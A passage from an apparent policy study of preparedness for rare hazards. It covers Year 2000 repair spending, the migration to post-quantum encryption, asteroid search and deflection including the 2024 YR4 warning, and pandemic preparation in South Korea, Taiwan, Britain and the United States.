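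By September 1998, a British scheme to train 30,000 "bug busters" for small firms had attracted only about 100 people. The government then made the course free, and more than 44,000 eventually took it.

The United Nations brought together officials from more than 100 countries in December 1998. Two months later, the International Y2K Cooperation Center opened in Washington with World Bank money. The center sent out bulletins, put national coordinators in touch with one another and collected reports from 159 countries around the date change, but it could not order any country to act.

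### What it cost and what happened

The US Commerce Department estimated that American government and business spent about $100 billion on the problem, including about $8.5 billion by the federal government. Consultants' estimates ran from $134 billion to $225 billion. Australia's official estimate was A$12 billion. Worldwide estimates ranged up to $500 billion. These figures include more than the cost of the defect, because many organisations took the opportunity to buy new systems that they would have needed soon anyway.

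Hundreds of failures became public after 1 January 2000, but none caused serious disruption. An American spy satellite system could not process its data normally until 3 January. Equipment that warns pilots of dangerous wind shifts failed at eight sites for about two hours. Japanese operators could no longer monitor some nuclear safety systems. When he took the job, Koskinen had predicted that everyone would ask what the fuss had been about if things went well, and people did ask that afterwards.

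### The case that most of it was waste

The economist John Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that governments should have repaired a few critical systems in advance and fixed the rest only if they broke, a policy known as "fix on failure". He had published his doubts in 1999, before anyone knew the outcome. He points to Italy, where the official Y2K committee first met in February 1999 and repairs were confined to critical systems. Italy had plenty of computers, yet it fared about as well as Australia. Small firms and schools that had done nothing also reopened in January with few problems.

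Quiggin also thinks officials could have learned more from 1999. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their accounting systems already had to handle the new date. The Gartner Group, a consultancy, had predicted that 35% of all failures would happen in 1999, which implied about twice as many afterwards (65 ÷ 35 ≈ 1.9). Since nobody had reported a critical failure in 1999, Quiggin concludes that the best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

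That calculation gives too much confidence, because not all faults appear early. Accounting programs handle future dates, so their faults do, but a control system that reads only today's date would not process a 2000 date until that year arrived. The satellite and wind-warning failures were of this kind. Still, there was other evidence that failures would be manageable. According to the President's Council, more than 70% of companies in surveys had experienced a Year 2000 fault before the date change, and the public had noticed almost none of these faults.

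Quiggin's explanation for the spending is persuasive. Managers who recommended fixing systems only when they failed would get little credit if this worked and might be sued if it didn't, while those who recommended checking everything could always say afterwards that the checks had prevented a disaster. He suggests that this is why the alarm was greatest in English-speaking countries, where people sue more readily. Fear of blame had also pushed the Ford administration towards mass vaccination in 1976. It can evidently make a democracy act early, but it gives officials no reason to stop when the danger turns out to be smaller than they thought.

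### The reply

The Senate committee judged all the spending necessary. It accepted that other countries had done better than expected and gave several reasons. Many had done more repair work in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised, using methods and software developed by those that had started early. Multinational companies had repaired their foreign operations and pressed their host countries to act. Countries that started too late to repair everything had put extra staff on duty or gone back to manual operation. The committee also admitted that American officials had known little about how far other countries relied on computers.

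Repair costs support the point about borrowed methods. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) reported that repairing a line of a business program cost $1 to $2 in 1996, and that experts expected a shortage of programmers to push the cost above $4. Automated tools instead cut it to a few cents. The US Social Security Administration had more than 50 million lines to check. Repairing that many lines would cost $50 million to $100 million at the 1996 price, but $1.5 million at three cents a line.

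Quiggin asks why, in that case, Australia didn't wait and borrow the solutions as Italy did. Waiting might have been better for Australia alone, but if every country had waited, there would have been nothing to borrow, and nobody in 1996 knew that the price would fall. The International Y2K Cooperation Center adds that the early starters depended most on computers, so they had the most to lose by waiting.

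Embedded chips are the strongest evidence of waste. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of them to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests had lowered the expected rate to 0.001%, or ten in a million. Suppose it costs $100 to check a chip and the check always prevents the failure. Whether that is worth doing depends on what the failure would cost:

| Cost if the chip fails | Expected loss at a 2% failure rate | Expected loss at a 0.001% failure rate |
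|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $40 | 2 cents |
| $1 million | $20,000 | $10 |

For ordinary equipment, the check is not worth $100 even on the pessimistic forecast, so Quiggin's policy was right from the start. For a chip that controls something vital, the check is well worth the money at a failure rate of 2% but pointless at 0.001%. Officials could learn the lower figure only by testing many chips, and by the time they had it, organisations had spent most of the money.

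### What the comparison can prove

Australia's repair programme was thorough, while Italy and other late starters were more selective but still repaired critical systems. The selective approach worked about as well for less money. That is very little evidence of what would have happened if nobody had repaired the programs that run banks, payrolls and tax collection, where dates matter most.

A better test would compare similar organisations that did and did not repair their systems. Nobody carried one out, and Quiggin rightly complains that Australia accounted for its whole programme in a self-congratulatory 17-page report. The closest evidence comes from Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. By mid-February 2000, its contractors had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, mostly from doctors and hospitals that had not upgraded their systems. Unrepaired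 programs did therefore fail, but the consequence was that Medicare sent the claims back.

A country that reported no failures may still have had some, because companies had no reason to publicise faults they could fix quietly. Thirty-two countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, though reliable news services had reported incidents in many of them.

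On this evidence, repairing the large financial and administrative systems was probably worth the money, but much of the checking of ordinary equipment was not. It is unknown how much of the $100 billion went to each. The programme passes the test of acting before most of the harm occurred. It also changed the outcome, though by less than its managers claimed.

### Russia and China

In February 1999 the Senate committee published *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. The report included the Gartner Group's estimate of the share of companies and government agencies that would have at least one critical failure, and computer scientist Howard Rubin's estimate of what full repairs would cost.

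| Country | Forecast share with a critical failure | Estimated repair cost, as a share of 1996 GDP |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 15% | 2.5% |
| United Kingdom | 15% | 3.7% |
| Australia | 15% | 2.5% |
| Italy | 33% | 2.8% |
| Japan | 50% | 2.3% |
| Russia | 66% | 7.3% |
| China | 66% | 0.5% |

None of these countries suffered serious disruption. If the forecasts had been right, failures would have been more than four times as common in Russia and China as in the United States, a difference that would have been noticed. Either the two countries caught up during 1999 or, more probably, the forecasters had overestimated both the danger and how much these countries relied on vulnerable computers. Some outsiders feared that Russian gas supplies would fail, but Finland's gas company, which bought all its gas from Russia and knew the system well, publicly and correctly disagreed.

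This is weak evidence about regime type. Russia still held contested elections in 1999, so China is the clearer example of an autocracy, but there is no reliable account of how much China repaired. The forecasts followed wealth and business ties more than politics. Gartner grouped democratic Italy with autocratic Singapore, and India with Saudi Arabia.

The International Y2K Cooperation Center concluded that governments' reports on their own readiness were more accurate than outsiders' forecasts, because national coordinators knew the public would hold them responsible. This may be true of some countries, but when almost nothing goes wrong, every optimistic forecast looks accurate, including those from officials who had not checked. Britain's independent assessments are a better model for hazards where a false report could do serious damage.

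### Replacing encryption without a date

Governments are now organising a similar repair of encryption systems. Much of the encryption that protects bank transfers, software updates and private messages depends on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is quick, for example, but finding the two factors of 3,233 takes longer. Ordinary computers have so far been unable to find the factors when the numbers are hundreds of digits long. A large enough quantum computer, which uses the physics of very small particles to solve certain problems much faster, could do it.

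No such machine exists yet. GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026) reports that most industry experts expect one, possibly as soon as the 2030s, but that their estimates vary widely. The remedy is post-quantum cryptography, which means encryption methods based on mathematical problems that quantum computers are not known to solve quickly. As in the 1990s, organisations have to find and replace the old methods everywhere they use them.

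Fix on failure is a poor policy here, because an adversary can copy encrypted files today and read them once it has the machine. Michele Mosca, a Canadian mathematician, put the resulting deadline in a simple form. If files must stay secret for *x* years, replacing the encryption takes *y* years and the machine arrives in *z* years, there is a problem whenever

*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose an organisation's files must stay secret for ten years and the replacement takes six. A file sent just before the replacement is finished must stay secret until year 16. If the machine arrives in year 12, its owner can read the file four years too soon. The organisation should have started at least four years earlier, but it can't know that without knowing *z*. A government that builds the machine will also have good reason to keep it secret, so nobody can rely on news of its arrival as the signal to start.

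Governments have therefore set dates of their own.

| Government | Main dates |
|---|---|
| United States | New national security systems must comply from January 2027; federal agencies replace key exchange by 2030 and digital signatures by 2031 |
| United Kingdom | Complete plans by 2028, the most important systems by 2031 and the rest by 2035 |
| European Union | Member states start by the end of 2026, finish high-risk uses by 2030 and as many others as feasible by 2035 |
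| China | Work on separate national standards, announced in 2025 without a date for completing the change |

The British and EU dates come from official plans published in 2025, and the American dates are more recent. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the separate date for signatures. Key exchange, by which two computers agree on a secret key, comes first because it protects the files that adversaries can store. Digital signatures, which prove that a message or program is genuine, become unsafe only when someone can forge them.

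The methods resemble those of the 1990s. The White House budget office has told agencies to replace their encryption in phases and submit plans (Kelley, 2026, *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption*). The US standards institute, NIST, has issued guidance on dealing with the most sensitive systems first (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*).

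Progress is slow. GAO examined 24 large federal agencies and found that none had fully carried out the preparations that official guidance requires, such as listing vulnerable encryption, estimating costs and planning tests. The most common problems were a lack of expertise and of any process for making the lists. Agencies were at roughly the same stage with the Year 2000 problem in 1997. GAO made 89 recommendations. It first issued these findings confidentially in September 2025, so some agencies may have improved since. Suppliers' products are also incomplete. Ivezic (2026), in *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*, reports that MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, found suppliers already shipping the new key exchange but lagging on signatures.

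In 2024 the White House estimated that the change would cost federal agencies about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, excluding national security systems. That is close to what the federal government spent on Year 2000 repairs, before adjusting for inflation. The estimate is shaky because agencies that haven't listed their encryption can't know what replacing it will cost. It was also based on the later deadline.

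A deadline that a government sets for itself is weaker than one set by the calendar, because a president who can bring it forward by five years can also push it back. There will also be no single date on which everyone learns whether the work succeeded, and no obvious time to stop. When GAO proposed in 2000 that the Year 2000 methods be applied to computer security, the White House budget office replied that the Year 2000 problem had been much simpler, because it had a fixed deadline and the technical threat did not keep changing.

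The threat changed twice within a week in late 2026. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum-computer attack on two of the new standards, found with unreleased AI models. According to Otto's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026), the attack slightly affects the standards' mathematics but poses no risk to current security. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their models had separately found weaknesses in some of the older encryption now protecting the internet. These weaknesses do not affect the new standards or pose an immediate threat to the public, but both companies brought forward the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027.

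Organisations had been planning around the arrival of a quantum computer, but the older encryption may now fail sooner for a different reason. The new standards may also need replacing one day. In its advice of 2 December, the US National Security Agency therefore gives as much weight to being able to replace encryption as to its strength, since equipment bought today may stay in use for years.

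## Searching for a rare hazard and testing a defence: asteroids

If a large asteroid is going to hit the Earth this century, the impact already has an exact date, as the Year 2000 problem did. Nobody can know that date until astronomers find the asteroid and work out its orbit, so defence begins with a search.

Small asteroids are far more common than large ones. NASA's rough estimates show how steeply the danger changes with size.

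| Width | Average time between impacts | Number near the Earth's orbit | Likely damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 metres | 100 years | 5 million | Broken windows and injuries across a city |
| 140 metres | 20,000 years | 25,000 | Mass deaths in a city or region |
| 1 kilometre | 700,000 years | 900 | Worldwide disaster |
| 10 kilometres | 100 million years | 4 | Mass extinction |

Even small asteroids can do harm. In February 2013 one about 18 metres wide, which no telescope had detected beforehand, exploded over Chelyabinsk, in Russia, with the force of 30 atomic bombs. It injured more than 1,000 people, according to *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), an audit of the American programme by the NASA Office of Inspector General.

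On these estimates, the chance that an asteroid of 140 metres or more will hit in any given century is about 1 in 200. Finding an asteroid doesn't change its path, but it lets astronomers calculate where it will be for the next hundred years or so, and almost all turn out to be harmless. If astronomers have found 45% of these asteroids and cleared them all, the chance of a surprise is

1/200 × 55% ≈ 1/360

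At 90% it would be 1 in 2,000. The search therefore has some value even if it never finds an asteroid on a collision course.

If it does find one, early discovery makes the asteroid much easier to deflect. To turn a direct hit into a miss, a spacecraft has to move the asteroid about 6,400 kilometres, the Earth's radius, off course by the day it arrives. Ignoring the effects of orbital motion, which usually help, a push ten years ahead has to change the asteroid's speed by only 2 centimetres a second, compared with 20 centimetres a second for a push one year ahead.

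### A mandate without money

In July 1994 fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark scars as wide as the Earth. The House of Representatives then asked NASA for a programme to find the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre. The Space Review's *US space policy and planetary defense* treats the collision as the focusing event that put asteroids on the political agenda. It was an unusual focusing event because it happened on another planet and hurt nobody. In 1998 NASA set a goal of finding 90% of these large asteroids within ten years. It reached the goal in about 2011, with a budget of a few million dollars a year for most of that time. Existing telescopes could find large asteroids because they are bright.

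Congress set a much harder target in 2005, a year after astronomers briefly gave a large asteroid called Apophis a 2.7% chance of hitting the Earth in 2029. A new law gave NASA until 2020 to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide, but provided no money. For several years NASA spent less than $4 million a year on the search. *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019) points out that this was less than NASA's headquarters staff spent on travel.

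| Fiscal year | White House request | Amount received | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $3.7 million | $3.7 million | Four years after the law |
| 2011 | $20.8 million | $7.8 million | White House wants to send astronauts to an asteroid |
| 2012 | $20.4 million | $20.4 million | Congress grants the larger sum |
| 2014 | $40.5 million | $40.5 million | NASA wants to move a small asteroid near the Moon |
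| 2018 | $50 million | $76 million | Congress adds money for a deflection test |
| 2019 | $150 million | $157 million | NASA builds the test spacecraft |

The case for the search was the same in 2012 as in 2005. Dreier, of the Planetary Society, an American group that campaigns for space exploration, argues that the money came because NASA needed a destination for its astronauts and asteroids had become a useful option. He also suspects that Congress took an interest in the deflection test because it would give work to a Maryland laboratory with no other planetary mission lined up.

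The Chelyabinsk explosion may have had little effect on funding. In 2014 the Space Review credited it with a temporary rise, but the rise lasted, and Dreier notes that the White House had settled its request for 2014 before the explosion. Congress had cut a request in 2011, and the explosion may have discouraged it from doing so again, but this is doubtful because Congress had also funded the 2012 and 2013 requests in full. The Planetary Society's *How Planetary Defense Grew More Than 4000% in 15 Years* concludes that events in space lead to new policies, while funding depends on what is happening inside NASA.

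Astronomers had found 24% of the 140-metre objects by September 2014 and about 45% by April 2025. At that pace NASA would reach 90% in about 2048, nearly thirty years late.

The law was still useful because it contained a number and a date, which made it harder to forget than a vaguer law. NASA's auditors cite it as a model of a measurable goal. In 2020 they used it to press the agency to ask for the money to finish the search, and NASA later committed to building a dedicated space telescope.

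### One full-time official

The 2025 audit found that NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office, which leads the American effort, had one full-time civil servant and part-time staff who did the work of about three more. NASA's strategy lists 42 tasks for the office to oversee or carry out with others. Another NASA office drafted a study of these problems in 2023 but never released it, because it expected resistance from the agency's leaders.

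The auditors think planetary defence suffers because it belongs to a part of NASA whose scientists care most about discovery, and where it has to compete with missions to Mars for money. The public supports the work. In a 2023 survey, six in ten Americans said that watching for dangerous asteroids should be a top priority for NASA.

Underfunding has also made the new telescope more expensive. NEO Surveyor will detect asteroids by their heat, so it can find dark ones that reflect little light, and it can search closer to the Sun than ground telescopes can. NASA expected the project to need $174 million in 2023 but gave it $90 million. After this and earlier shortfalls, the estimated cost rose from about $1 billion to $1.6 billion, and the launch slipped from 2026 to June 2028 at the latest, though engineers were aiming for autumn 2027. Reaching the 90% target will then take 10 to 12 years,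 until about 2037 to 2040. According to the audit, NASA has no funded planetary defence mission to follow it.

The search has slowed a little in the meantime. *Newsletter December 2026* (2026), from the European Space Agency's NEO Coordination Centre, reports 43,227 known near-Earth asteroids of all sizes, but this year's discoveries are a few hundred behind last year's.

### Hitting an asteroid on purpose

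In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid 151 metres wide that orbits a larger one, Didymos. Neither threatened the Earth. NASA chose a pair because astronomers could measure a very small push by timing the orbit before and after the impact. Dimorphos's orbit had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes, and the impact shortened it by about 33 minutes. NASA had defined success as a change of more than 73 seconds. Much of the push came from debris that flew off backwards.

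The result is encouraging, but it shows why early warning matters. DART changed the speed of Dimorphos by about 2.7 millimetres a second. At that rate, an asteroid would take 75 years to move one Earth radius off course. An asteroid 60 metres wide and as dense as Dimorphos would have a sixteenth of its mass, so the same impact would change its speed by about 4.3 centimetres a second and move it that far in about five years. The impact might also break the asteroid into pieces, which could reduce or increase the danger.

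These figures hold only if other asteroids respond as Dimorphos did, and nobody knows whether they would. Europe had planned to have a spacecraft at the asteroids to watch the impact, but its governments declined to pay for it in 2016. In 2019 they approved a replacement, Hera, which reached the asteroids in November 2026. Its first images show that a crater the size of a stadium has flattened one face of Dimorphos, while other areas look the same as they did just before the impact. Hera will now move closer and release two small satellites. Its most useful measurement will be the mass of Dimorphos, which engineers need to work out how hard DART pushed it.

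### The warning about 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024 a NASA-funded telescope in Chile found an asteroid that had passed the Earth two days earlier. Three centres, one in California and two in Italy, separately calculated a roughly 0.05% chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. The estimate rose to 1% on 27 January, peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, and fell to 0.004% six days later. The peak was higher than any estimate for Apophis had been.

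The asteroid, 2024 YR4, was on the same course throughout. What changed was how precisely astronomers knew it. Suppose the observations allow the asteroid to pass anywhere along a line a million kilometres long, with every point equally likely, and the Earth, 13,000 kilometres wide, lies somewhere on that line. Then the chance of an impact is

13,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1.3%

Better observations shorten the line. If it shrinks to 420,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance is

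13,000 ÷ 420,000 ≈ 3.1%

Once the line no longer reaches the Earth, the chance of impact falls to almost nothing. An asteroid that will miss can therefore look more and more dangerous until shortly before astronomers rule out an impact. In *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for NASA, Borzych (2025) records that Davide Farnocchia, who calculates orbits at the Californian centre, told officials in January to expect the estimated chance of impact to rise.

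Two international groups had agreed in advance who would do what. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) connects observatories, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together space agencies. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018) sets three triggers.

| Action | Who acts | Chance of impact | Width | Time to impact | Did 2024 YR4 qualify? |
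|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a warning | IAWN | Over 1% | Over 10 metres | Any | Yes |
| Prepare on the ground | Governments | Over 10% | Over 20 metres | Under 20 years | No |
| Plan space missions | SMPAG | Over 1% | Over 50 metres | Under 50 years | Probably, but the agencies waited |

SMPAG chose the 1% threshold as a compromise between alarming people too often and warning them too late. It set the minimum asteroid size for preparations on the ground as low as 20 metres because the damage at Chelyabinsk was unexpected. The explosion therefore had a clearer influence on the rules than on the budget.

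On 28 January Kelly Fast, the acting head of NASA's planetary defence office, notified NASA's leaders, the White House and the federal emergency agency. The next day IAWN sent the United Nations and SMPAG a notice, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025). It put the chance of impact at 1.3% and the asteroid's width at 40 to 90 metres, and warned of blast damage up to 50 kilometres from the impact site. The places at risk lay in a band from the eastern Pacific across northern South America and Africa to South Asia. The UN's space office told member states on 30 January. Nobody had used this procedure before outside an exercise.

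The asteroid had probably also met the condition for planning a space mission. But SMPAG's members decided in early February that it was too soon, according to the *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025). Astronomers could keep observing until April or May, and a few months' delay would matter little when the possible impact was almost eight years away. The decision was sensible, but it also means that the third trigger is only advice, which the agencies can set aside when it is inconvenient.

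Astronomers then followed the fading asteroid with larger and larger telescopes. The chance of it hitting the Earth fell below 1% on 20 February, and IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) gave the all-clear four days later. The James Webb Space Telescope later measured the asteroid at about 60 metres wide. There was still a chance of about 4% that it would hit the Moon. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) used new Webb images from February 2026, when no telescope on the ground could see the asteroid, to show that it will miss. It will not hit the Earth in the next hundred years either.

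Officials handled this warning much better than their predecessors handled swine flu in 1976. They published the probability, explained what would change it and put off expensive action until they knew more. The press made some mistakes, including a newspaper map that wrongly showed the danger zone over countries outside it, but Borzych found most of the coverage accurate.

The system also had some luck. Radar could have settled the matter within about a week of the discovery, but the best instrument, at Arecibo in Puerto Rico, had collapsed in 2020. The operators of the remaining American radar, at Goldstone in California, had two days to act, but it was the holiday season and nobody alerted them. In January wildfires forced the Californian centre to evacuate, and Farnocchia kept its calculations going from his home in Idaho.

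The asteroid could also have faded from view while the danger was still uncertain. IAWN had warned that the chance of impact might reach "a couple tens of percent" by April. The next good view from the ground would have come in 2028, four years before the asteroid might hit. In Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth's Defenses*, a scientist named Michel called a successful deflection "not infeasible" but said it would have left no room for error. NASA engineers calculated that a scouting mission could in theory have left in December 2025, but Brent Barbee, who led the work, said nobody can yet prepare one so quickly.

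Warnings like this will probably become more common. Farnocchia told IAWN (2025) that a 1% chance of impact from an asteroid of this size should come up about once in 50 years, but new telescopes will find many more small asteroids. If the calculations are right, about 99 of every 100 asteroids that reach 1% will miss, so officials will have to issue many correct warnings that look like false alarms.

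### Europe, Japan, China and Russia

The United States pays for most of the search and flew the only deflection test so far. Europe runs its own impact calculations and is building new survey telescopes, and it chaired SMPAG during the 2024 YR4 warning. Japan's space agency also calculated the odds of impact for 2024 YR4 and studied whether Hayabusa2, a spacecraft already in flight, could deflect it.

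China plans its own deflection test. In 2024 Chinese scientists named 2015 XF261, an asteroid about 30 metres wide, as the target and proposed a launch in 2027. One spacecraft would hit the asteroid while another observed, which would avoid the four-year gap between DART and Hera. China's space agency also belongs to SMPAG and took part in the February 2025 meeting.

Russia has the most experience of the hazard, since both the 1908 explosion in Siberia and the one over Chelyabinsk happened there. That experience has evidently not been enough to produce a large programme. Russian astronomers take part in IAWN, but Russia has not flown a deflection test or built a survey to match the American one.

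Democracies have led this work, but they also had the richest space agencies, and China is now following with a more complete version of the American test. This is better evidence for the importance of money and technical ability than for the importance of regime type. Cooperation also matters. Borzych notes that the observatories IAWN relies on cover only about half the world's time zones and that better contact with Asian observers would help fill the gap.

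### Where agreement would end

Preparing for asteroids has been cheap and uncontested. NASA received about $485 million for it from 2008 to 2019, while the federal government spent about $8.5 billion on Year 2000 repairs. Under these conditions, a democracy kept a search going for three decades without any deaths to prompt it. But NASA still missed the 2005 target. Few people had jobs or budgets that depended on the programme's success, and opposition can't explain the failure because nobody was lobbying against the search.

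There is little evidence about whether governments would agree on an actual deflection. Pushing an asteroid off course shifts its predicted impact point across the Earth's surface until the asteroid misses the planet. If the push is too weak, an asteroid heading for one country could hit another. For 2024 YR4, the possible impact sites stretched across three continents, and most of the countries on that path could not have launched a deflection mission or stopped one.

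International law doesn't settle who would pay for the damage, and the treaty that bans nuclear weapons in orbit could hinder the use of one against a large asteroid. IAWN and SMPAG can only coordinate, as Secure World Foundation's *Leading on global planetary defense efforts* points out, so individual governments would have to decide and act. SMPAG's legal working group studies these questions, but the funding for its coordinator ran out in August 2024.

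## Building reserves for an event with no date: pandemics

Astronomers can calculate a known asteroid's path for a century, but virologists cannot predict which virus will cause the next pandemic, or where or when it will start. They can name only the families of viruses most likely to cause it. A government therefore has to pay for reserves that may go unused for decades and may turn out to be for the wrong disease.

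These reserves take five main forms. Surveillance means that doctors and laboratories look for unusual illnesses and report them quickly. Legal powers let officials do things the law normally forbids, such as quarantining healthy people or reading their phone records. Stockpiles of masks, drugs and vaccines have to last until factories catch up with demand. Test and vaccine capacity means keeping laboratories, production lines and approval procedures ready, because nobody can store a test for an unknown virus. Exercises show whether the other four work together.

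Speed matters because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every three days, 100 cases become 12,800 in three weeks:

100 × 2⁷ = 12,800

If cases grow from 100 to 12,800 in three weeks, a health department that could trace every patient's contacts at the start can no longer do so by the end, so the same staff achieve far more if they start three weeks earlier.

Stockpiles are hard to defend because most of what they hold goes to waste. Suppose that in any year there is a 3% chance of a pandemic bad enough to need the masks in a warehouse, and that masks last five years. The chance that anyone will need a given batch before it expires is

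1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 14%

About six in seven batches of masks will expire unused. Buying them may still be right, but an official who looks only at the last few batches will think the money was wasted. Governments can reduce the waste by letting hospitals use the oldest masks and replacing them with new ones.

### South Korea and Taiwan

In May 2015 a man returned to South Korea from the Middle East with MERS, a coronavirus disease that kills about a third of known patients. He visited several hospitals before doctors diagnosed him, and the outbreak infected 186 people and killed 38. For more than two weeks the government refused to name the hospitals where people were catching it.

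South Korea then changed its infectious disease law to require officials to publish where patients had been and to let investigators obtain phone locations and card payments to trace contacts. The government raised the rank of the head of its disease control agency and hired more investigators. From 2016, regulators could approve diagnostic tests for emergency use before a full review. Hallett (2024), in the *Module 1 report* of Britain's public inquiry into Covid-19, adds that South Korea built spare isolation beds and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly.

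On 17 December 2019, about two dozen South Korean specialists rehearsed their response to an imaginary family returning from China with pneumonia of unknown cause. They worked out how to test for an unidentified pathogen. The timing of the exercise was lucky, but the arrangements they rehearsed already existed. A week after the country's first Covid case in January 2020, officials asked companies to develop tests, and approved the first one about a week later.

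Officials used the new powers to publish patients' movements in such detail that neighbours could sometimes identify them, and the national human rights commission objected.

Taiwan's preparations date from SARS, another coronavirus disease, which infected about 350 people there in 2003. The authorities sealed a Taipei hospital with roughly 1,000 staff and patients inside, while the city and central governments disagreed over who was in charge. In 2004 Taiwan set up a national command centre to bring agencies together in an emergency. On 31 December 2019, the day China's outbreak became widely known, Taiwanese officials began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan. They activated the epidemic command in January, a day before Taiwan's first case, and linked health insurance records to travel records so doctors could see which patients had been in China.

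### Britain

Britain had also received warnings about coronaviruses, but SARS had caused only one confirmed infection there and no deaths. In 2003 Philip Mortimer, a former head of virology at the public health laboratories, advised the country to build local laboratory capacity and provide contact tracers and isolation beds. Two years later the Health Protection Agency reported that tracing and quarantine had controlled SARS abroad without a vaccine, a treatment or a rapid test.

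The government planned mainly for influenza. Its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and its worst case in 2019 was an influenza that killed 2.5% of those who fell ill. With half of about 66 million people ill, that gives

66 million × 50% × 2.5% ≈ 820,000 deaths

Hallett concludes that Britain "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Planners recognised the size of the danger, but they concentrated on coping with a disease that had already spread and gave little thought to stopping the spread. England had four treatment centres for dangerous new airborne diseases, with two beds each.

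Two exercises in 2016 could have corrected this. In February, Exercise Alice simulated a MERS outbreak in England that grew from three patients to 50, with about 650 contacts. Participants discussed how South Korea had quarantined some 17,000 people the year before. They agreed on 12 actions, including a briefing paper on the Korean outbreak, a plan to expand testing and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone. Officials completed some of them, but not the Korean paper or the quarantine comparison.

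In October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, which began in the seventh week of a simulated influenza pandemic, too late to practise stopping the virus. The exercise produced 22 detailed lessons and the conclusion that Britain's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. A ministerial committee discussed Cygnus in February 2017 without mentioning that conclusion, and never met again. It had set up a board of officials to act on the lessons, but the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, when the government was preparing to leave the European Union without a deal. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, told the Covid-19 inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him that "essentially everything was in hand".

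According to The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?*, eight of the 22 recommendations were still incomplete in Scotland when Covid arrived. Secrecy made it harder for others to act on the findings. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, learned of Exercise Alice only in 2022, through the inquiry. Its chief executive said knowing about the discussion of quarantine would have changed local plans.

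### The United States

American governments put a lot of work into planning for pandemics. In 2005, as H5N1 influenza spread among birds, President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion for influenza preparations, including drug stockpiles and faster ways of making vaccine. In 2016, White House staff wrote a 69-page guide to the first decisions in an outbreak of a new disease. From January to August 2019, federal and state officials rehearsed their response to an imagined influenza pandemic that began in China and killed 586,000 Americans. In the exercise, they ran short of supplies and were unsure which agency was in charge, and they had little time to fix either problem before Covid.

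The national stockpile had meanwhile run down. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the government distributed about 85 million N95 respirators from it (masks that filter out most airborne particles) and never replaced most of them. In early 2020 the stockpile held about 12 million usable respirators. The health department had estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion, about 300 times as many.

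Testing failed for a different reason. The CDC designed its own test in January 2020, but a faulty component made it unreliable in most of the laboratories that received it. Other laboratories could have used their own tests, but the emergency declaration required them to get federal authorisation first. Regulators did not relax the rule until 29 February. South Korea used a similar legal power to speed tests up, so the difference was in how officials applied it.

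| Country | Recent experience | Strongest preparation | Main weakness | Reported Covid deaths per million, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | SARS, 2003 | Command centre and border checks | Slow to obtain vaccines | Under 1 |
| South Korea | MERS, 2015 | Testing and contact tracing | Intrusion on privacy | About 18 |
| United Kingdom | Mild influenza, 2009 | Influenza plans and drugs | No large-scale tracing or testing | About 1,100 |
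| United States | Mild influenza, 2009 | Plans and vaccine research | Depleted stockpile, faulty test | About 1,050 |

All four countries are democracies, so regime type can't explain the gap, but four cases are too few to prove that preparation does. Taiwan and South Korea are also easy to seal off, although Britain is an island too. Taiwan and South Korea both had many deaths in 2022, when a more contagious variant got past their controls, but preparation had given them time to vaccinate most people first.

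Experience of an earlier outbreak helped governments respond to COVID-19, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient. New Zealand had no SARS outbreak and had planned for influenza, yet it changed course in March 2020 and eliminated the virus for long periods. Canada lost 44 people to SARS and created a national public health agency in response, but its COVID-19 death rate in 2020 was more than twenty times South Korea's.

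### The Global Health Security Index

The Global Health Security Index was the most ambitious pre-Covid attempt to measure countries' preparedness. Two American organisations, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, developed it with the Economist Intelligence Unit and published it in October 2019. They scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 by using public information to answer 140 questions about each one. The questions fell into six categories: prevention, early detection, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", which includes political stability, effective government and public trust.

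The average score was 40.2. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. Taiwan had no score, because the index covered only countries that belong to the International Health Regulations, the treaty on reporting outbreaks.

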